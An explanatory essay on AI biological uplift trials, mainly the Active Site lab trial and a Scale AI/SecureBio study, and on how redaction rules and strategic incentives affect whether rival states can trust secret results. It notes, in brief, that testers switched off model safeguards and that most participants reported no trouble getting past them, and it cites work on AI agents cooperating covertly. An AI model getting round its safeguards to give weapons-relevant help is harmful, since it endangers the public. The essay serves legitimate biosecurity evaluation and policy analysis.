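# Secret biological uplift trials and whether rival states can believe their results

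## What is a biological uplift trial, and why must a rival believe it?

A biological uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on tasks relevant to biological weapons. Researchers give one group a model, give a comparable group less help (usually the internet alone), and set both groups the same tasks. Uplift is how much better the first group performs than the second. The models are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can explain a laboratory technique or suggest why an experiment failed.

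Researchers turned to trials when written tests were no longer enough to show whether AI models provide biological uplift. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A score like that is evidence that the model can answer expert questions, but it doesn't show whether an untrained person could use the answers in a laboratory.

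Companies can use trial results to decide on safeguards, and governments can use them to decide on rules. Two rival states could also base an agreement on them, promising to stop training more powerful models once a trial showed danger. Each state would then have to act on the other's results. Developers and governments withhold much of the detail behind such results because it could help an attacker, so neither state could fully inspect the evidence it was acting on. The evidence available to inspect also depends on how researchers design the trial.

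### The parts of a trial

A biological uplift trial starts with a threat model, a specific account of who might misuse an AI model and at what stage it might help them. In the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, the threat was an untrained individual. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. Because the trial tested novices, its results are weak evidence about a team of trained biologists. METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

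Because no responsible researcher asks participants to make a weapon, trials use a proxy task, a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed for the dangerous one. Active Site set five laboratory tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core of the workflow: keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain-language account of the trial, explains that the virus cannot replicate naturally and is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Hong and colleagues also spared participants from acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. They caution that success on the separate tasks would not show that someone could carry out a whole project alone.

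The participants have to resemble the people in the threat model. Active Site recruited 153 adults from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

Random assignment then decides who gets the model, so only chance separates the groups at the start. In the Active Site trial, 77 people joined the LLM group and 76 the internet-only group. An independent statistician made the draw with a program whose starting values came from random numbers that a US standards agency broadcast publicly at times the team had registered in advance. An auditor can therefore check that nobody steered the more able recruits into one group. The draw involves no biology, so it is one of the easiest parts of a trial to open to a distrustful outsider.

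Model access covers which models participants may use, with what safeguards, and how much training participants receive. Active Site's LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using LLMs before being randomly assigned to a group. Firewalls blocked the internet-only group from using AI tools, but it could still use search engines, textbooks and YouTube. These choices are part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The course did not make everyone a skilled user. Models can interpret photographs of a failing experiment, but 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image.

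Researchers usually write a rubric, a guide that graders use to score participants' work. Active Site could instead rely largely on laboratory measurements, with a fixed pass mark for each task. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those of both groups so that the scientists assessing them could not tell whose work they had. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study had ended, but before they learned who had been in which group. They disclose both the change and its timing, so readers can judge whether it was innocent.

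Researchers decide much of the final analysis in advance. They register a primary outcome, the one comparison by which the trial will be judged, so that they cannot search the data afterward for a flattering result. Active Site's primary outcome was completion of all three core tasks.

### What the Active Site trial found

Over eight weeks, the participants worked 39 four-hour sessions without instruction from staff. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Four of the 77 people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, the LLM group would still do at least this well by chance about three times in four.

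| Task | LLM group | Internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

This result does not prove that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the LLM group would finish. Completion rates were near 6%, so one or two lucky people could change the outcome. The team calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

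The partial results, however, favor the LLM group. When the researchers split four of the tasks into smaller steps, the LLM group did better at 21 of 22 (16 of 17 in Active Site's plain-language account). A statistical model of how far each participant got put the probability that LLM access had a positive effect at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Those percentages don't measure how large the effect was. The best guide to its size is an analysis of all five tasks together, which the team devised after the trial. It estimates that LLM access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

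### A second study with a much larger effect

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The study, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, used eight sets of biology problems, all done on a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. The researchers had scores from experts working without AI on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of those.

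The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without a model. The researchers randomly assigned another 47 people, who had technical training, to one condition each, typically for a single long task. Some participants found a few of the questions posted online in full, and the researchers could not rule out that people in the internet-only condition used AI elsewhere. Still, it is hard to attribute an effect this large to the questions found online, and AI use in the internet-only condition would have made the measured effect smaller.

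The two results are compatible because they measure different skills, and a model can greatly increase what a person knows while making them only slightly better at lab work. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers. In the Active Site trial, participants also had to turn a correct answer into living cells or usable DNA over days of lab work. Completing the workflow meant succeeding at all three tasks, so a modest gain on each could easily go undetected in a sample where about nine people finished. Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

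Lack of laboratory practice, which no chatbot can supply, explains only part of the gap. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and the Active Site transcripts, which record what participants asked the models and what the models answered. It looks at a planning step in the DNA task that needs a computer and no manual skill. According to the original records, 56 people in the LLM group got this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan going into their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded at the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. Some of the failures that had looked like poor manual skill therefore began with bad advice from the models, although nobody can know how many of those misled would have failed anyway.

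This matters for any forecast because models improve faster than people's practice at the bench. Developers have since replaced every model tested in either study with a stronger one. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts, and they think a new trial could find greater uplift. Neither the 5.2% nor the 4.16 measures what people could do with the best models of late 2026.

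The episode also bears on whether a rival could believe a secret trial's results. A published trial had left its readers with a partly wrong idea of why novices failed, and correcting it took the raw transcripts and notebooks. A secret trial would keep those kinds of records from a rival.

Governments already publish results that outsiders have to take largely on trust. UK AISI, the British government body that tests advanced AI models, gives one in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts who used models to write a plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. The institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* says the institute has also reported internal studies in which novices with an LLM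 could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That sounds more alarming than the Active Site result, but whether the two conflict depends on how hard the tasks were and how the comparison group did, which the quoted sentence does not establish.

### Why a halt needs belief on both sides

A conditional halt is an agreement to stop training more powerful models once a stated condition is met. No such agreement is in force. If two states tied one to uplift trials, the condition would be a positive finding, meaning a trial result that uplift has reached the agreed danger level. A negative finding is a result that it has not.

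Suppose state A tests its newest model and reports a positive finding. State B must then stop training along with A, based on an experiment that A designed and ran. If the finding is wrong, B has given up progress for nothing. If B thinks A wanted a pause for other reasons, B may not stop, and then A has little reason to stop either.

Accepting a negative finding is risky for B, even though nobody has to give anything up. B has to tolerate A's continued training of more powerful models, and if the finding is wrong, the danger remains while both governments believe they have checked for it. A negative finding is also harder to prove than a positive one. If A had presented the Active Site result as a negative finding, B could fairly have replied that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds, and that many participants barely used what the models offered. B could make those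 objections only because Hong and colleagues published their completion rates, their planning assumptions and their data on how people used the models. The same applies to A when it judges B's trials.

The two states would also have to agree on what counts as danger, and the choice of task could decide the answer before the trial began. Models of the same generation produced a fourfold gain on computer-based problems and no detectable gain in finished laboratory work. A government that wanted to keep training would prefer to measure finished laboratory work, while one that wanted its rival to stop would prefer the computer-based problems. The existing literature has no agreed threshold for a dangerous gain, but it offers some reference points. METR's essay, which a member of the Active Site team wrote, mentions a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future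 trial might find. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift, in a repeat of the trial, with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it does connect a trial result to the harm that a halt would be meant to prevent.

Trials are also slow. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is trivial for a state, but it took a team of four more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR suggests running in-depth trials about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between, provided the developer can still tighten safeguards or reverse a release and the risk between trials is tolerable. Rival states would need to decide how long a negative finding stays valid and whether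 it covers a model that did not exist when the trial began.

Some evidence suggests that sharing results can help people agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, estimates of biological risk converged into a notably narrower range once respondents had seen the Active Site results and one another's forecasts. But those respondents were not adversaries, and the investigators meant to publish the trial. Rival states may start with much less shared information. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI models. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had decided not to release the framework publicly. A rival that hears of a negative finding under such a framework may not know what the testers were looking for, let alone whether they looked hard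 enough.

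## What is withheld from a trial report, and why?

Testers withhold parts of a trial report for several reasons, and the reason determines who could safely see the material and how long it has to stay secret. The most serious reason is information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will help someone cause harm. If a trial's files show how a novice got through a difficult step, an attacker could use the same method, even years later.

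An attention hazard is the risk created by pointing people toward a danger they might have overlooked. For example, an attacker would learn where to start from a report that singled out the stage at which a model helped most, even if the report didn't explain how to do the work.

Developers also withhold information for commercial reasons unrelated to weapons, to protect their unreleased models, their training data and the tests they have paid for. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the outside evaluators who tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed the company's approval to publish, unless they ran their tests independently on the released model. METR, one of the evaluators, published its full report, so these terms don't always keep results from the public. But readers of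 an approved report may not know whether the company asked for anything to be removed.

Testers also keep tasks private so they can reuse them. Developers train models on text from the web, and a model that has seen a test's questions may score well by recalling the answers. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, lists keeping test data out of training among the signs of a sound evaluation. Trial participants can also find published questions. Zhang and colleagues gave each question set a code name to make cheating harder, and stopped collecting data early on one public set because participants had found its questions online.

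A company can waive commercial secrecy, and testers can publish a test they no longer plan to use, but neither step makes hazardous information safe to publish. A reader can't tell from a gap in the report which of these reasons explains it, so a government could cite public safety to withhold a result that is embarrassing rather than dangerous.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes what to share and with whom, sorting 18 kinds of information into three tiers. As a starting precaution, it advises testers to share something more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create an information or attention hazard. The guidance is voluntary and reflects the preliminary thinking of the Forum's members, which are AI developers with commercial interests in what stays private.

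| Tier | Same audience whatever the result | Audience depends on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question; scientific field; outline of methods; participants' background; limitations; methods and results for public benchmarks | Models tested; sample tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Full threat model; detailed interpretation of results; model enhancements |
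| Private | Training data; private datasets | Specific model vulnerabilities |

The public tier is fairly detailed. Readers should learn whether the evaluation was a controlled trial, how much biology the participants knew, how much experience they had with AI, and how the comparison group performed. They should also learn about weaknesses such as low statistical power (a poor chance of detecting a real effect). If testers used a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the Forum wants the full methods and results. For other benchmarks, it asks for one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. The main findings should include an overall risk level before and after the developer adds safeguards.

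Trusted networks include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and intermediary organizations. They may see the full threat model, unless the threat is too severe to share even with them. They may also see a detailed interpretation of the results, including what success at a proxy task implies about real harm. The Forum uses "model enhancements" to mean elicitation techniques, such as extra training or added tools.

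In-depth methods matter most for a halt agreement because the Forum treats uplift studies as an exception. It says that most publicly available evaluations benefit from open discussion of their methods, but that the detailed methods of uplift studies should stay within trusted networks or remain private. Distinguishing an outline from an in-depth method takes judgment. Active Site disclosed that it had lowered one pass mark after the trial ended, but a more cautious organization could have classed that as in-depth detail and left it out.

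Only people who need the information to reduce the risk should see the private tier, including the developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, national security agencies. This tier includes the data the developer used to train the model to do better at a biology benchmark, and the private datasets that testers use to run evaluations.

A rival government appears on none of these lists. Unless an agreement gave it special access, it would see what the public sees.

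### What an attacker gains and a skeptical reader loses

A full threat model is the part of the file closest to an attack plan. It sets out who might act, by what route, and which stages would be hardest for them, so it would give an attacker a shortlist already narrowed by experts. But without it, a reader can't judge whether the trial tested a stage that matters. Testers could truthfully report no uplift on a step that was never much of an obstacle. A state also has reason to keep a detailed threat model secret because a rival might mistake it for the kind of planning that weapons treaties forbid.

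The trial's protocol is its full plan of tasks, materials, instructions and timing. An attacker could use it as a tested training course. Proxy tasks reduce this danger but don't remove it, because the skills carry over to the real tasks. If the protocol is withheld, though, readers cannot tell whether the tasks were set at the right difficulty. A trial in which nearly everyone in both groups fails, or nearly everyone succeeds, will show little uplift however capable the model is.

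A detailed grading rubric describes a correct answer and the mistakes that lose marks, so an attacker could use it to check a plan without consulting an expert. Without the rubric, however, readers can't tell what the graders counted as success. For example, UK AISI reports that models multiplied novices' odds of writing a feasible plan by 4.7, but the meaning of that number depends on what its graders accepted as feasible.

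Transcripts can be more dangerous than any of these, because they may contain the model's most useful answers and the questions that produced them. Skeptics would also struggle to assess a trial without them, as the re-examination of the Active Site trial showed. The Frontier Model Forum has no separate entry for transcripts or rubrics. Both would presumably count as in-depth methods or detailed results, and a transcript that showed how to defeat a safeguard would count as a vulnerability.

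Publishing the elicitation method would teach an attacker to get more out of a model than ordinary users do. But without it, readers can't check whether the testers tried hard enough, which is the central doubt about any negative finding. Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but the Forum did not find enough consensus to put them in the public tier. It suggests that developers could instead publish how many hours they spent, or general principles such as whether the model had tools. The number of hours is useful evidence of effort, though a team can spend many hours on techniques that don't work.

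Secrecy is easiest to defend for specific model vulnerabilities. Publishing one would show attackers how to make a particular model give hazardous answers. Readers lose little evidence about uplift when it is withheld, at least where testers had switched the safeguards off anyway, as they did for Active Site. They do lose evidence of how well the released model's safeguards work. The secrecy can also be temporary, since the Forum would allow wider sharing once the developer has fixed the vulnerability, or after a set period such as 12 months.

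### Why a dangerous result comes with less detail

Under the Forum's results-dependent rule, the audience for eight of the 18 items can change with what the testers find. For example, testers would normally name the model, but not if they found that it had an exploitable vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. The table treats two other items as fixed, but according to the footnotes, testers may also choose, out of the same caution, to hide the specific branch of biology or describe the participants only in general terms.

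The Forum also reports that some experts think "inability" claims, that a model lacks a dangerous capability, deserve more openness in every category. If testers find no dangerous capability, their records should contain less information that could cause harm. The developer is also asking others to rely on the claim, so outsiders need to be able to check it. But when a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum says researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level.

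In a conditional halt, the finding that requires both states to stop would therefore be the least documented. State B might have to stop training on the basis of a rating such as "critical".

The rule makes more sense for company reports to the public, which is the use the Forum had in mind. A company that reports danger in its own model may have to add safeguards or delay a release. That burden falls mainly on the company itself, so readers have less reason to suspect exaggeration. Under a halt agreement, the burden would also fall on the rival.

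The argument about inability claims is also weaker for uplift trials than for simpler tests. A trial that finds no uplift still has a threat model, a protocol and a rubric, which would help an attacker however the participants scored. Under the Forum's table, in-depth methods likewise stay out of the public tier whatever the result. A state that followed the table would withhold them even after a negative finding, when its rival would most want to know how hard the testers had looked. The argument works better for transcripts, since conversations that failed to help a novice probably contain less that would help an attacker.

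A results-dependent rule can also give away the result. If a state published a long report after every negative finding and then issued a single line, its rival would guess that the latest finding was positive. The two states could prevent this by agreeing before each trial what the report would contain, whatever the result. They would then have to accept either more hazardous detail after a positive finding or less evidence after a negative one.

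### The case for informed openness

Zhang and colleagues had a positive result and published it. They concede in their impact statement that the paper creates an attention hazard, because readers learn from it that people with little training in biology can now perform at or above expert level with a model's help. They defend publication as "informed openness," arguing that concealing the evidence would hide a rapidly changing risk and make it harder to develop governance, training and access controls. They left out operational detail and reported mainly aggregated results.

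Even so, they released far more than a risk level. They named the models and gave the score on each set of problems, including one where the models did not help. On a long virology task, participants averaged 0.53 with a model and 0.58 without. The team suspects this was because it had given participants the key scientific paper, so they had to read rather than search for information. It also admits that it accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for that task. A skeptic needs admissions like these, and it is hard to see how an attacker could use them.

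The paper also reports that 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. The Forum, by contrast, restricts even a general statement that a model can be exploited, without naming the model or the method, to trusted networks. Publishing the figure could encourage someone to try, but the argument for publication is stronger in this case. The models were already available to the public, so an attacker could have learned the same thing by asking them questions, while governments and customers might have gone on assuming that the safeguards worked without the figure to correct them.

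Informed openness supports telling the public that a danger exists and how large it is. Zhang and colleagues did not extend it to operational detail, and it would be harder to apply to a trial that uncovered a new route to a weapon, because the main finding might itself be hazardous. But their paper is good evidence that a positive finding can be published with its sample size, scores, uncertainty and known mistakes. A state that reported only a risk level for a similar finding would be withholding more than safety required.

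### What the law lets developers redact

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires summaries, not full trial reports. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer that releases a new frontier model must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

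The developer may redact these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of any redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, so readers can at least see whether a gap concerns commerce or safety. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

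Developers must keep redacted information for five years, but this rule covers only what they cut from a published document. A developer that never put its transcripts or notebooks into such a document could discard them without breaking the rule, leaving later investigators nothing to check the summary against.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same grounds for redaction and the same five-year period, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). The version the governor first signed was stricter. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes duties to hire an independent auditor each year and to make unredacted safety protocols available to state officials, neither of which is in the amended section on transparency.

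Illinois has since adopted audits. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will give an independent auditor access to unredacted versions of what large developers publish, although a developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and make no copies. The auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether a trial's result is correct. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report.

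EU officials can see much more. Developers that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* agree to send the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's most serious risks. They must explain the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and more if the office asks. They must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market. The public gets a summary at most, from which developers may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

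Random samples make it harder for a developer to show only flattering exchanges. But the developer draws the samples itself, and the Code does not require anything like the public random numbers that Active Site used to assign its participants. Readers would also learn little from five exchanges about a trial as large as Active Site's.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that EU regulators presume a developer who follows it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

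The Code comes closer than the American laws to what a halt would need, since it gives a foreign regulator detailed evidence about models that US companies built. But it allows redactions even in the AI Office's copy when a national security law that binds the developer requires them. If the United States classified the results of an uplift trial, even European officials, who are not its rivals, might not see them. The report is also due only when a model goes on the market, after the developer has trained it, with a possible delay of up to 15 business days. A model that a government tested and kept secret would never require a report.

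## Why would a rival doubt a result it cannot inspect?

A state that reports a trial result may want its rival to act in a particular way, whatever the trial found. A rival that can't inspect the evidence has to ask whether the state would have said the same thing if the result had been different.

State A might announce that its trial found dangerous uplift, even if it found none, to make state B stop training. A halt would preserve A's lead if A is ahead. If A is behind, it could use the halt to catch up in areas the agreement leaves open, such as making chips or using existing models. A state that planned to keep training in secret would gain the most.

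A might also find danger and deny it, which would let A keep training and hide from B how capable its newest model was.

A false alarm could also hurt A, because a conditional halt would stop A's training along with B's. That gives B some reason to believe a positive finding, provided that the halt would hurt A and that B can check A has stopped. B has much less reason to believe it if A's training has already stalled for lack of chips. A false denial does A no immediate harm, since A carries on as before.

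### Why an announcement alone may tell a rival little

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something a receiver does not, and who gives a report before the receiver takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. As their interests move closer together, the reports become more informative, in the sense that the receiver can expect to do better.

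A made-up case shows why exact reports fail. Uplift is measured from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. B wants its restrictions on AI to match the true value, while A always wants them 10 points tighter. If B believed A's exact reports, A would add 10 points to each one. B would learn to subtract them, and A would add more.

A can, however, credibly report whether uplift is above or below 30. B would respond with the middle of the reported range, setting its restrictions at 15 for a low report and 65 for a high one. When the true value is 30, A wants restrictions of 40, halfway between those two responses. Below 30 A prefers 15, and above 30 it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie. If A wanted restrictions at least 25 points tighter than B did, no report would be credible.

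According to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a sender can reveal everything when the two sides' interests coincide, but nothing useful when they are directly opposed. Rival states fall in between, because both would suffer from an outbreak but each would prefer the other to take on the burden of preventing it. Their announcements may therefore be informative. But a conditional halt depends on a yes-or-no answer, and a state that wants its rival to stop regardless of the evidence will always answer yes.

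Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) applies similar reasoning to states on the brink of war. War destroys lives and wealth, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail is that each has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it. In Fearon's model, one state decides how much to demand from another, which can give way or fight. Letting the second state announce what it would fight for doesn't help if it loses nothing by making the announcement. If threatening to fight brought a smaller demand, a state with no intention of fighting would make the same threat, so the first state learns nothing from it.

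A rival can dismiss even a true warning if it expects a bluff. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight because they knew Russia had a motive to issue them whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." A state whose secret trial did find uplift could be disbelieved in the same way, because its rival would expect it to claim uplift even if the trial had found none.

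Fearon argues that a signal is informative when it requires a sacrifice that would deter a bluffing state. State A could stop its own training before asking State B to do the same. A state that had found no danger would be less willing to take that step, especially if it was in the lead. But if B refused to stop, an honest A would have lost ground to B for nothing.

Even if B believed A's finding, it might refuse to stop training because it expected A to resume later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to AI and puts more weight on his other main explanation for war, that states can't always commit themselves to a deal.

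### When silence counts against a state

Willingness to fight is hard to document, but a trial leaves records that someone could check. This makes the problem less like cheap talk and more like what *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls "verifiable disclosure," in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it, so a rival can treat silence as evidence.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to show why buyers assume the worst about what a seller leaves out. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples, that the seller has counted them, and that any label must be true. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty, so the seller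 does best to give the exact number. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the same process, known as unraveling, among companies. The company with the best news discloses it, which makes silence look worse for the company with the second-best news, and so on until all have disclosed.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and states that it assumes the buyer can detect when the seller is withholding something. In effect, the buyer can check both the facts in the report and the seller's claim to have reported everything.

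Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few pieces of data. The seller then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. In the Active Site trial, the LLM group did better at cell culture and virus production but slightly worse at DNA assembly. A state with these results could publish only the first two if it wanted its rival to halt, or only the DNA assembly result if it wanted to keep training. The rival would notice the gaps and discount the report only if it knew that the trial had five tasks.

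Silence is weaker evidence of bad news when it could have an innocent explanation. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news whose disclosure would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news. Some silent managers have nothing to report, so investors can't assume the worst about all of them, and this lets managers with bad news keep it to themselves.

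The apple market would change in the same way if a law stopped some sellers from labeling their boxes. An unlabeled box might hold 90 apples, because the law barred the seller from labeling it, or only two, because the seller chose to hide the number. Buyers would offer a price somewhere in between, and the seller with two apples would profit from leaving the box unlabeled.

Safety gives a state an excuse for secrecy, much like the excuse a company has for withholding information whose release would itself do damage. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, developed a theory of why managers disclose selectively even when they could make verifiable announcements. A state may keep trial transcripts secret because an attacker would copy what they describe, just as a company may keep a valuable plan secret because competitors would copy it.

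Honest and dishonest states can give the same excuse for refusing to share transcripts, so a rival can't tell from a refusal whether a state is honest. If both states followed the Frontier Model Forum's rule, under which the amount of detail shared depends on the results, the rival would expect the least detail after a positive finding. An invented finding would therefore look much like a real one.

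The risk of helping an attacker does not justify withholding every fact about a trial. An attacker would gain nothing from learning the number of participants, how they were assigned to groups or the number of tasks. If A withheld those facts, B should respond as Grossman's buyers do and suspect that they point to less danger if the finding was positive, or to more if it was negative.

### How much suspicion reduces belief: an illustrative calculation

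Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much suspicion can reduce the effect of A's announcement on B's belief. In this example, which uses invented numbers, B initially thinks there is a 30% chance that A's model has reached the agreed danger level. An honest state announces danger in 95% of the cases where it is real and, through error, in 5% of the cases where it is not. A strategic state always announces danger because it wants B to stop.

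Imagine 1,000 trials by each kind of state. In each set, the danger is real in 300 trials and absent in 700.

| Announcements of danger | Danger real | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest state | 285 | 35 |
| Strategic state | 300 | 700 |
| Strategic state, with review | 300 | 140 |

B's belief after an announcement should equal the share of announcements that are true:

- If A is certainly honest: 285 ÷ (285 + 35) = 0.89.
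- If A is equally likely to be honest or strategic: (285 + 300) ÷ (285 + 300 + 35 + 700) = 585 ÷ 1,320 = 0.44.
- If a review also stops 80% of the strategic state's false announcements and nothing else: 585 ÷ (585 + 35 + 140) = 585 ÷ 760 = 0.77.

The honest state's trial is equally accurate in all three cases. B's belief falls by half between the first case and the second only because B is unsure whether A is honest or strategic. If B were certain that A was strategic, the announcement would leave its belief at 0.30. With these numbers, a 38% chance that A is strategic is enough for B to think a real danger no more likely than a false alarm.

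An announcement also damages the announcer's reputation. Strategic states make 1,000 of the 1,320 unreviewed announcements, so when B hears one from A, it should raise its estimate of the probability that A is strategic from 0.50 to 0.76. An honest state can't avoid this by choosing its words more carefully, because a strategic state could copy them.

The review restores most of B's lost belief even though it misses one false announcement in five. But the review helps only if B trusts it. If B thought that A controlled the reviewers and that they would approve anything, B's belief would stay at 0.44.

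Whether B should stop at a given level of belief depends on the stakes. At a belief of 0.44, stopping is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent in the dangerous case is more than about 1.3 times the harm an unnecessary halt would do. At 0.77, the ratio need only be about 0.3. A government that feared a pandemic might therefore stop on weak evidence. Doing so routinely would reward false alarms, and a rival that noticed would have more reason to raise them.

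In the mirror case, A reports a negative finding and B worries that A wants to keep training. The honest state misses 5% of real dangers, which is 15 of the 300, and correctly reports no danger in 665 of the other 700 trials. The strategic state now denies danger every time. The probability that the danger is real despite the denial is:

- If A is certainly honest: 15 ÷ (15 + 665) = 0.02.
- If A is equally likely to be honest or strategic: (15 + 300) ÷ (15 + 300 + 665 + 700) = 315 ÷ 1,680 = 0.19.
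- If a review also stops 80% of the strategic state's false denials and nothing else: (15 + 60) ÷ (15 + 60 + 665 + 700) = 75 ÷ 1,440 = 0.05.

Suspicion again accounts for most of B's remaining doubt, which is nearly a one-in-five chance that A is training more powerful models past the danger level. But the assumption that an honest trial misses only 5% of real dangers is generous. If the two states had set the danger level at a doubling of the odds of success, which the Active Site trial had about a 36% chance of detecting, an honest trial of that size would miss 64% of real dangers, or 192 of the 300. With the same 5% rate of false alarms, B would still put the chance of danger after a negative finding at 192 ÷ (192 + 665) = 0.22, slightly higher than if a possibly dishonest state had reported the same finding from a strong trial.

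### Why a state may refuse the access that would settle the doubt

Even an honest state may have good reason not to let B examine everything. Fearon cites Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan might have gained better terms by correcting the Russians' mistake. But Russia had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

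*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it gives the monitoring state a dangerous military advantage. In the paper's model, if one state needs more access than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though an agreement would leave both better off.

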